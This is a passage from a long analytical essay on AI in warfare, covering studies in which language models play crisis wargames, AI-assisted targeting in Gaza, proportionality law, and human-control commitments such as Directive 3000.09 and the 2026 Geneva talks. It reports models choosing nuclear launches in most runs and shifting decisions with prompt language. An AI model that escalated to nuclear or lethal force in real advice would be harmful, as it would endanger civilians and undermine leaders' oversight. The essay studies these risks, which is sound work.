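Touchent concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect. It does have the larger effect, but the prompt language probably matters too. Among runs that reasoned in Japanese, the Japanese prompt cut launches from 11 in 30 to 2 in 30. Japanese history also doesn't fully explain the results. French cut Sonnet's launches to zero as well, while French and Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

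The wording of a prompt can affect a model's decisions in ways nobody intended. With no instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of its English runs. After Touchent added a sentence telling it to do all its analysis in English, which it presumably did already, it launched in 93 percent. An official who added a harmless-looking sentence to an advisory program's prompt could change its advice without noticing. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had smaller effects. They raised nuclear recommendations by at most 8 points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models.

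Payne suggests that models also choose differently because they have no life to lose, whereas fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This is plausible for real leaders, but it can't explain the differences that Lamparth and his colleagues found, because their experts were in no danger either. Restraint in a model also doesn't seem to require fear. In the English runs where Sonnet was about to win, it used moral language unprompted in 13 answers and launched in only one of them. It launched in 11 of the 17 answers without such language. Touchent notes that this doesn't establish cause, since the model may write moral sentences when it is already likely to show restraint.

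A model also has no voters, and the only political pressure on it comes from its briefing. In Payne's games, nearly all of that pressure was against backing down. Allies would defect if the leader did so, rivals would see weakness, and the media were watching for it. A real president would also hear from a public that didn't want a war and from allies downwind of the fallout. Researchers could add these pressures to the briefing, but the added text may not have the intended effect. When Lamparth and his co-authors included three priorities from the president, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though the last priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. This was perhaps because the first priority was to protect American lives.

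### A head-on attack

Simulators can produce unusual tactics as well as unusual strategy. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents fought simulated duels between F-16 fighters armed with guns. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five rounds to nil. By most accounts it relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which American pilots' training rules discourage.

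Those rules exist because two aircraft flying at each other may collide, so they aren't evidence that the attack is a bad tactic. If one practice fight in a hundred ended in a collision (an invented figure), a pilot who flew 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. No air force would accept that in training, but a pilot whose alternative was being shot down might accept a 1 percent risk.

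The simulator also made the attack easier than it would be in the air. The agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, whereas a real fighter has only imperfect sensors to locate its opponent, and a head-on shot lasts only a moment and leaves little room for error. The agent may still have found a tactic that human pilots had neglected because they never got to practise it. A test of this would need to give the agent realistic sensor data, penalise a collision as heavily as being shot down, and check whether the agent still attacked head-on.

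### Johnson's argument about context

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has argued that machines can't grasp the context needed to interpret a move in a crisis. On this view, a program can learn that troop movements often come before an attack without understanding why a particular government is moving its troops at a particular time. According to Payne's summary, Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) makes the related argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

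The newest results make the broad version of the claim hard to defend. In Payne's games, the models discussed reputation and bluffing. One Claude player recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Models also use facts they were not given. In a sample of answers from the nuclear benchmark, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

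Payne's figures for how well the models predicted each other also look impressive, partly because his measure is lenient. He counted a forecast as correct if it was within 50 points of the opponent's move, and Claude's forecasts were 66 percent of the time. On his scale, sanctions are worth 20 and a ground offensive with sustained bombardment is worth 70, so a player who expected sanctions and got the offensive would have predicted correctly.

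Johnson can also cite a game that Gemini lost after a wrong forecast. Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it then predicted another threat and lost that turn to an all-out nuclear attack. The attack was one of GPT-5.2's two accidents, though the move GPT-5.2 had chosen was already extreme. People have missed attacks in the same way, so the example would support Johnson's argument only if experts did better in Gemini's position, and no experts played.

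His argument about signalling is untested for a similar reason. Payne found that opponents backed down after 25 percent of nuclear-level moves, but he doesn't report how often they did so after conventional moves. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether nuclear signals made opponents more or less likely to back down.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of Johnson's claim, that models can draw on a great deal of knowledge about strategic context but don't reliably give weight to the right parts of it. How likely Sonnet was to launch depended on the language it reasoned in, which has nothing to do with the state of the crisis. In the nuclear benchmark, six of the eight models answered about the same whether the prompt raised the possibility of a tactical or a strategic nuclear strike, a distinction most strategists consider important.

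### From a game to a leader's desk

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it, and giving advice differs in several ways from making a move in a game.

An adviser can propose something that isn't on the list. When Jensen and his co-authors added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the crisis answers and 39 percent of the others. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The fixed options forced a choice between cooperating and refusing, so the refusal rates in the main results (about 70 percent for two of the models) probably overstate those models' opposition to arms control.

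The game setting can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Someone who wins a board game with a nuclear strike hasn't shown any willingness to kill people, and the same may be true of a model that has been told it is playing an academic game. Rivera and his colleagues addressed this problem by telling their models that the actions would have real consequences, but neither group can know how its models interpreted the prompts.

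The largest gap in the six studies is that none had a person receive a model's advice and then decide. The effect of that advice depends on how the leader handles disagreement with the model. Suppose that, without advice, a leader would make a nuclear threat in 50 of 1,000 crises, and that a model recommends a threat in 200 of them, independently of what the leader thinks. The two would then disagree in 230 crises, with only the model favouring a threat in 190 and only the leader in the other 40.

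| Leader gives way when the model urges a threat | Leader gives way when the model urges restraint | Threats in 1,000 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 50 |
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 65 |
| 50% | 50% | 125 |
| 50% | 10% | 141 |
| 10% | 50% | 49 |

In the last row of these invented numbers, the model recommends threats four times as often as the leader would make them alone. The leader still makes slightly fewer threats than before, because this leader follows the model's advice mainly when it recommends caution. Even a perfect comparison of models with people would not reveal this.

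In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine, which gives some reason to hope that people behave like the leader in the last row. But the soldiers were judging information about a target, and a president in a crisis might welcome a machine that agrees with hawkish advisers.

Lamparth and his colleagues' game would be a good way to test how a model's advice changes people's decisions, because researchers already know what 48 expert teams do in it without advice. They could give new teams a model's recommendation, chosen at random to favor either force or restraint, and count how many teams change their plans in each direction. They should also show some teams several answers from the same model. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of a crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. A president who saw that two of the five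 answers favored a nuclear threat and three opposed it would probably rely on the machine less than one who saw only the first answer.

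## Can machine recommendations change what is accepted in war?

An experiment of that kind would show how a machine's advice changes a single decision. Over thousands of decisions, the advice might also change what people regard as normal. A norm is a shared standard of what is appropriate, whether or not it is law. Norms in war can concern what is right or lawful, or what is prudent, such as the belief that a competent army strikes quickly. Scholars have proposed several ways machine outputs could shift these norms, but have tested few of them directly.

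### How a habit becomes a standard

Political scientists usually trace norms to public argument, where states debate a weapon for years and then agree to restrict it. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also grow out of practice, the ways armed forces repeatedly develop, test and use weapons. They distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as the rule against attacking civilians, from procedural norms about what works well for an organisation, such as a habit of spending ten seconds on each alert.

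They argue that procedural norms can change what fundamental norms mean. Everybody may still agree that soldiers must take care to spare civilians, but "taking care" comes to mean taking ten seconds because the job allows no more time.

Machine recommendations could change what the law accepts in war, because the law requires "feasible" precautions and judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done. Both standards depend partly on what competent armies normally do. If most armies review a target in one minute, a lawyer will find it harder to argue that a reasonable commander would have taken an hour. The standard can also rise. Once software can compare a target file with last week's satellite image in seconds, a commander who skips the comparison has less excuse.

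Bode and Huelss (2017) give the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. A protocol that the main naval powers had accepted in the 1930s required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but both sides ignored it. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because American submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific. The rule had become weaker in practice, though its text was unchanged. Acceptance can also end, as it did with landmines, which armies used for decades before states negotiated a convention against them.

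The best modern evidence comes from air defence. Bode and Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that air defence systems have already changed what counts as meaningful human control. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Ruigrok (2026) reports Bode as saying that the people who supervise these systems sometimes have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target. Armed forces still describe these supervisors as in control.

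Much of the relevant practice is secret, so Bode's team talks to officials in private, reads manufacturers' brochures and compares military systems with similar civilian ones. She found that more people spoke up after air-defence crews had accidentally fired on their own side. These methods are good for finding out how the systems work, but less useful for learning what operators believe is right.

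A habit is a norm only if people think it appropriate, and their reaction when someone exposes it is one sign of whether they do. After the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, the Israeli military pointed to its stricter rules rather than defending such speed as normal, which suggests that the older standard still had some force, at least in public. Air-defence crews can more easily justify a ten-second decision, because a missile is on its way.

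### A number in place of a judgement

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that removing emotion does not make killing more humane. They argue that systematic killing, in which people become objects for a process to sort, erodes both the victims' moral standing and the killers' sense of their own responsibility. A machine-generated score could have this effect. An analyst who has to decide for herself whether a man belongs to an armed group must think about the reasons, but she can check whether his score of 0.82 is above a threshold of 0.80 without thinking about him at all.

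Armies were replacing judgements with numbers long before machine learning. In Vietnam, the US military scored villages on how firmly the government controlled them, and officials manipulated the data. Later, the US used drones to attack people whose movements looked like a fighter's, without knowing their names. Newer software makes it easy to score a whole population.

The "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" shows how a number could turn into a standard. The US military used it to limit how many expected civilian deaths an officer could accept without asking a superior, and sometimes set it at zero. The value only determined who could approve a strike, so a strike below the limit could still be illegal. But people tend to anchor on a figure they have just seen, and an officer with a limit of ten may come to think of nine as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine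 by 2018.

Abraham's sources said that in Gaza the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender marked. If so, commanders set this limit, and the software gave officers thousands of occasions to apply it. An officer who follows such a rule doesn't have to ask whether killing a particular man justifies 15 other deaths.

The most direct evidence that algorithms create moral distance comes from hiring. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, describe research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people rated job applicants as more robotic and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected the applicants.

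A similar effect could make it easier to approve a strike on someone marked by software. But in the Israeli experiments, soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine. The researchers measured approvals, which can't rule out that soldiers saw the targets as less human but also distrusted the machine. If the effect occurred, it wasn't strong enough to outweigh their caution.

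### When the list never runs out

The law of war doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies sometimes choose restraint for moral or practical reasons, and Shereshevsky points out that they also leave targets alone because they lack the capacity to attack them all. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that limited capacity has kept destruction well below the legal maximum. They worry that software that finds lawful targets much faster removes this limit, so that destruction rises without anybody breaking the law.

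The legal test of proportionality wouldn't prevent this, because it compares each attack's expected civilian harm with its expected military advantage. If 100 attacks that each kill five civilians pass the test, 1,000 similar attacks can also pass, raising civilian deaths from 500 to 5,000.

A simple model shows when the argument holds. Suppose an army finds *T* lawful targets in a month, wants to attack a share *w* of them, and has enough aircraft and bombs for *B* strikes. It then carries out *wT* attacks or *B* attacks, whichever is smaller.

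| Lawful targets found (*T*) | Share it wants to attack (*w*) | Strikes it can carry out (*B*) | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 400 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 20% | 400 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 400 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 400 | 90 |

With these invented numbers, an army that finds ten times as many targets carries out far more attacks, even if it leaves most targets alone. To stay at 90 attacks, the army in the first row would have to reduce the share of targets it attacks from 90 to 9 percent.

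But the share may not stay fixed. An army that needs to destroy 90 launchers can stop at 90, and if it has 1,000 to choose from, it can pick the ones farthest from people's homes. Having more targets to choose from could then reduce civilian deaths. The restraint argument is strongest when an army wants to strike as much as it can, and Shereshevsky worries most about conflicts in which hostility has already weakened the other reasons for restraint. He says the argument is theoretical and that nobody knows whether destruction would be much lower without the software.

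### Would stricter proportionality rules help?

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes planned with the help of software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets.

The fixed threshold is a poor fit for their concern about the number of strikes, because it applies to each strike separately. With a threshold of five expected deaths, an army could carry out 400 strikes that each killed four civilians, causing 1,600 deaths without any strike exceeding the threshold. Officers might also start to treat the threshold as an allowance, which is the danger with the American cut-off values.

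Restricting strikes to high-value targets would have more effect, since it would shorten the list of targets. But the restriction depends on how "high-value" is defined, which Shereshevsky recognises as a difficulty. An army under pressure to produce targets could broaden the definition, as the Israeli army reportedly did with its definition of a Hamas operative.

Applying either rule would also require a way to tell which strikes count as assisted by software, which is difficult when a system such as Maven may contribute only one map layer or image to a decision. If unassisted strikes remained under the looser rule, a commander could avoid the stricter one by using a human staff, even if the staff made more mistakes. Shereshevsky adds that the defending side might move more fighters and equipment into civilian areas to gain protection from the rule.

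A limit on the *total* civilian harm expected over a week or a campaign would address scale more directly. It would still give defenders a reason to hide among civilians, and it would depend on estimates that can miss people, such as displaced families in an outbuilding.

### Losing practice at moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill, which people develop by making difficult choices and lose if machines make the choices for them. Just as Bainbridge's plant operators lost the ability to run the plant, an officer who no longer makes difficult choices might lose the ability to notice that a lawful strike is still a bad idea, or the confidence to say so. If a generation of officers learned the job this way, few people in the army would object to such strikes.

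Some evidence from medicine shows that skills can fade quickly once people start using AI. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of colonoscopies before they started using AI. Some months after they started, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was about 22 percent. But other changes at the centres may have contributed, and spotting a growth is a different skill from weighing civilian deaths.

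Practice improves judgement only when people learn the results of their decisions. Officers who approve air strikes often never find out who was in the building, so years of experience may make them more confident without improving their judgement. Software could help if it showed them the results of earlier strikes. Vallor accepts that technology can strengthen moral skills as well as weaken them. No study of soldiers has measured either effect, which makes this the least tested of the proposals about conduct in war.

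### Who answers for going to war?

The decision to start a war involves different people and different law from decisions about how to fight it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect that decision. An automated defence system might respond to a cyberattack with an action that amounts to war, or a decision-support system might advise leaders. Erskine and Miller expect such advice to spread soon, but call their forecast speculative. They know of tests and of AI in intelligence work, but cite no case in which a leader went to war on a machine's recommendation.

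One worry is that leaders will credit a machine with abilities it only imitates. A language model's fluent answer about an enemy's plans can look like careful reasoning. A leader may then treat the machine as if it could bear some of the responsibility, which would let the leader "off the moral hook". Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes the moral agency of people, institutions and machines. A state is an institution that can deliberate and answer for what it does. If its leaders pass part of that responsibility to software that can't answer for anything, nobody is left responsible for that part.

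Leaders have blamed their intelligence agencies for bad wars, and AI would give them another excuse. Voters might not accept it, because they could be angrier with a president who trusted a program than with one who trusted a general. Research on this would have to measure how responsible leaders feel separately from how much the public blames them.

A prediction may also lower the standard of evidence for using force. Some states claim a right to strike first if an attack is imminent. Suppose a program raises an alarm in 90 percent of the weeks before an attack and in 2 percent of all other weeks, and an attack follows one week in 500. Over 500 weeks, it will raise about 10 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so only about 8 percent of alarms will be followed by an attack. A leader who hears that the program catches 90 percent of attacks could easily think an alarm means an attack is almost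 certain.

If states came to accept such alarms as proof of an imminent attack, the written rule on self-defence could permit many more wars without any change to its wording. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* points out that lawyers have given this question little attention because they have mostly studied other aspects of military AI.

### Speed, retaliation and imitation

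Norms about what is prudent can change even if nobody's view of right and wrong does. For example, militaries may come to believe that faster is always better. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes situations where time is inherently short from those where the pursuit of speed makes it short. A ship's crew facing a missile has only seconds because the missile is so fast. The building at Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the time pressure came from the American plan.

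Armies may find it hard to tell these situations apart if they judge their software by how many minutes it saves. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that armies that associate success with the speed and scale of targeting leave less room for deliberation. An officer who spends half an hour on a fixed target would then look slow, even though nothing is lost by waiting.

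Expectations about retaliation could change too. If both sides in a crisis have systems that can respond within seconds, a government that waits a day to investigate may fear looking weak. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the possibility that, after an attack by an autonomous weapon, a state would retaliate mainly to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". In that case, disapproval of autonomous weapons would add to the danger. A state might instead accept that the attack was a malfunction and hold back. Without real cases, it is hard to say which reaction would become usual.

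States also copy their rivals, often without knowing whether the rival's system works. Erskine and Miller argue that technology companies encourage this. The companies profit from warning about global competition, though they may also believe the warnings. In 2025 Google cited global competition when it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI, lobbying for the right to train on copyrighted material, said the AI race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost that access and Chinese ones kept it.

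Refusing military work used to be common in the industry and is now less so. This is one of the better-documented norm shifts in this debate, since the companies' old and new policies are both in writing. But contracts and politics, rather than machine recommendations, seem to explain it. Bode told Ruigrok that companies that try to limit military use have come under growing pressure, so some evidently still try to limit it.

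Imitation isn't inevitable either. Most nuclear-armed states say they will keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, although automation could make retaliation more certain. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that fear of autonomous weapons could build support for oversight, even though neither the United States nor China is ready to slow its pursuit of AI leadership. Hill and Gerras call machines that kill without human approval "probably inevitable". Bode objects to this way of talking about AI because it hides the choices that officials and designers make. It can also be self-fulfilling, since a government that considers its rival's autonomous weapons inevitable has a reason to build its own.

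### Could machines raise the standard?

Human conduct in war leaves plenty of room for improvement. The Australian cadets who shot men holding cameras, for example, were in no danger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge, and that a robot would have none of these. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait to find out whether a stranger reaching into his coat has a gun, whereas a soldier may shoot in case he does. Arkin proposed software that would check every lethal action against the law and block any that broke it.

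Hill and Gerras argue that having a person approve each action may be worse than letting a well-designed machine decide. In a fast war, they expect people to fall behind and improvise, for example by approving recommendations in batches, accepting them without scrutiny, or changing the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. A machine designed only to advise would then be in charge. They suggest that an AI designed from the start to be sensitive to human risk might make "more compassionate choices", but they don't describe a working system. Their argument also assumes that the war can't slow down, which is true of missile defence but not of strikes on most fixed targets.

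Refusing to use such a machine could also be wrong. Filler (2026) writes in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI accepts harm he could have avoided, and that he isn't blameless just because a person pulled the trigger. This is persuasive if the commander has good evidence that the AI is more precise. But Filler's example concerns AI that is "less proven", so the commander doesn't yet know which choice will kill more people. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* argues that, until data show otherwise, nobody can rule out that AI will become a powerful tool for upholding the law of war.

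Machines could also expose standards that people leave unstated. A commander may never say how many civilian deaths he would accept to destroy a launcher, and may not know, but somebody has to choose a limit before it can be programmed. Investigators could then read that limit. They could also run 1,000 old cases through the software again, changing only the neighbourhood, to see whether it allows more civilian deaths in some districts than in others. An officer questioned that many times would notice the purpose. A learned model is harder to read than a written limit, but investigators can test it in the same way. They would need access to do any of this, and the Pentagon hasn't even published its report on Minab.

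In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make the most serious reply to Arkin. They accept that machines may one day obey the law better than people, but oppose autonomous weapons even then. In a related essay, they stress the importance of choosing not to use force. A soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, such as a young conscript bathing in a river, but a machine that follows only the legal rules would shoot the conscript.

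Suppose soldiers meet 1,000 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill and 1,000 civilians whom they may not. They kill 800 of the fighters, spare the other 200, and kill 50 civilians. In the same situation, a machine kills all 1,000 fighters and 5 civilians. The machine kills far fewer civilians but more people in total, 1,005 against 850.

Designers could avoid this by giving the machine stricter rules than the law requires, such as never firing at a fighter who poses no immediate threat. It might then do better than the soldiers on both counts. But a government at war might not choose those rules or keep them. It could remove them from every machine at once, which would be easier than persuading or frightening each soldier in a human army into giving up mercy.

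### Was it the software?

Even clear evidence that armies had become more destructive wouldn't show that AI had changed a norm. Officers might be following looser orders while still believing those orders were wrong. The cause might also have nothing to do with AI. IE University's *When AI Goes to War* notes that cheap drones flown by people are already making restraint harder in Ukraine, by changing the pace of fighting and the perceived drawbacks of using force.

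Gaza, the most cited case, illustrates the difficulty. According to Abraham's first investigation, Israel attacked about 190 targets a day in its 2012 campaign, between 100 and 120 in 2014, about 140 in 2021 and about 430 in the first five weeks of the 2023 war. The military already had its target-producing machine in 2021, yet the daily rate that year was lower than in 2012. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 then transformed Israeli attitudes and orders. This suggests that hostility and loose rules were the main reasons for the jump, although the software may also have improved after 2021.

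AI may have had more influence on how long the bombing could continue. The campaigns of 2012 and 2021 ended within two weeks, and the much longer one in 2014 had the lowest daily rate, as would be expected if the army was running short of targets. In the latest war, the army reportedly had the Gospel to supply new targets.

Separating the causes would require a comparison. In a hypothetical case, officers in two brigades each approve 40 percent of proposed strikes that would probably kill five civilians. A new order then loosens the rules for both brigades, but only one gets the software. Approvals rise to 62 percent in the brigade without it and 70 percent in the other. If the brigades are otherwise alike, the order accounts for 22 points of the 30-point increase in the brigade with the software, and the software accounts for the other 8. To find out whether a norm had changed as well, researchers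 could ask the officers which strikes they considered acceptable, and ask again after the army had restored the old rules and withdrawn the software. If the officers still accepted the strikes they had come to accept during the war, the norm would have changed.

Outsiders can't make such comparisons because armies rarely disclose which strikes involved AI. Marijan reports that The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The victim, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, was a student aged 20 when an American strike in Iraq killed him in 2024.

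Researchers could test the restraint argument without secret data. They could give some officers a list of 10 lawful targets and others a list of 100 similar ones, with the same orders and aim, and ask which they would attack. If both groups chose about the same number of targets, a longer list would not by itself weaken restraint, but if they chose about the same share, the group with the longer list would choose about ten times as many.

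## What human role do states require, and can a person fill it?

Governments have set out in directives, declarations and summit statements what they expect of people who use military AI. Nearly all of these texts call for a human role, but they describe it differently. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target would meet the requirements of some but not others.

### Judgment, control and involvement

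The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, though people often say that US policy requires one.

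American diplomats have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a crew facing an incoming missile can't deliberate as long as an officer choosing a building to strike. That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes violations hard to prove, since nobody can show that 20 seconds of judgment was too little until the Pentagon defines how much is enough.

Many other governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Suppose an officer studies four square kilometres of empty farmland and launches a drone to hunt for rocket launchers there. A minute later the enemy jams the link, and she can't call the drone back. She has exercised judgment, which probably satisfies the American wording. Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about whether the limits she set on area and time count as control. Britain uses several phrases. According to The Cove, its defence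 ministry's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while the wider framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The United States drafted the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration says states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand a system's limits, make judgments that fit the context and guard against automation bias. It isn't legally binding, and a state could provide the training but still give its officers no time to apply it.

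In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the decision but not the machines that inform it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's superiors would still have had full control over that decision if he had reported the false alarm as real. An early draft of the Political Declaration called for human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped the clause.

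The newest commitment is also the vaguest. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. He described it in three ways, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

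These are different promises. Requiring a person for *any* decision would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while requiring one only to *launch* a major operation could let a president order a war and machines choose every target in it. The Reuters account mentions no written text, no definition of "major" and no means of verification. Verification would be difficult even with a text. A satellite can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

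| Commitment | Human role | Covers software that only advises? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | Binds the Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Users must understand the system and guard against automation bias | Yes | None |
| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | None |
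| Trump-Xi understanding (2026) | A person takes part, at least in major operations | Unclear | No text reported |
| Geneva experts' report (2026) | Human control and judgment, as needed to comply with the law | Largely not | None so far |

### How the Pentagon applies its own rule

The directive requires an autonomous weapon that falls under its review process to pass one senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces receive it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and ran the nine-country aircraft experiment with Kahn, explained these steps to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary can waive either review in cases of urgent military need. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

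Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Publishing a few decisions, even with the technical details removed, would clarify what "appropriate" means more than another definition would.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update.

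The memorandum hints at what the update may contain. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition fits a person on the loop better than one who approves each strike. The memorandum also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable, but that sentence is about censorship, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, and doesn't assign responsibility for a mistaken strike.

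The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 leaves the same question open. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any.

Congress may write the current phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The directive requires designers to make judgment possible, but the bill would also require the Pentagon to ensure that people used it. A well-designed weapon with a crew that approved everything could therefore comply with the directive and break the law. The bill has not passed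 and, as far as the published extracts show, doesn't define "appropriate" either.

The Pentagon's guidance for AI in general is softer. A 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including oversight and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 posts.

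Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, also identified a weakness that more staff wouldn't fix. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, rather than an instruction that the department must follow.

### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but still have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement.

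According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. It no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them asked for which cut. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress what was lost.

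After the cuts, the person who uses the weapon must still exercise control and judgment, but the text no longer refers to the qualities that would let her foresee what the weapon will do or let an investigator trace what went wrong. The cuts also removed design and development, so the remaining duties fall mainly on people at the end of the process. A state could reply that the law of war already implies some of these qualities, since nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose effects they can't limit. If so, states would have given up little by mentioning them.

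The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

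Delegates spent much of the last night debating a few words. Some objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Russian objections to the procedural rules had already led organisers to cancel some formal sessions, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). The final compromise gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

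Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The committee wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing law of war is enough. That law does apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

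The Red Cross's approach would leave less to the judgement of individual officers than the American one does. If a state may not own a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee, no officer has to decide whether she understands it well enough to launch it. The American approach leaves that decision to her and the Pentagon's reviewers. It also keeps open the possibility that such a weapon would sometimes spare civilians whom a cruder one would kill.

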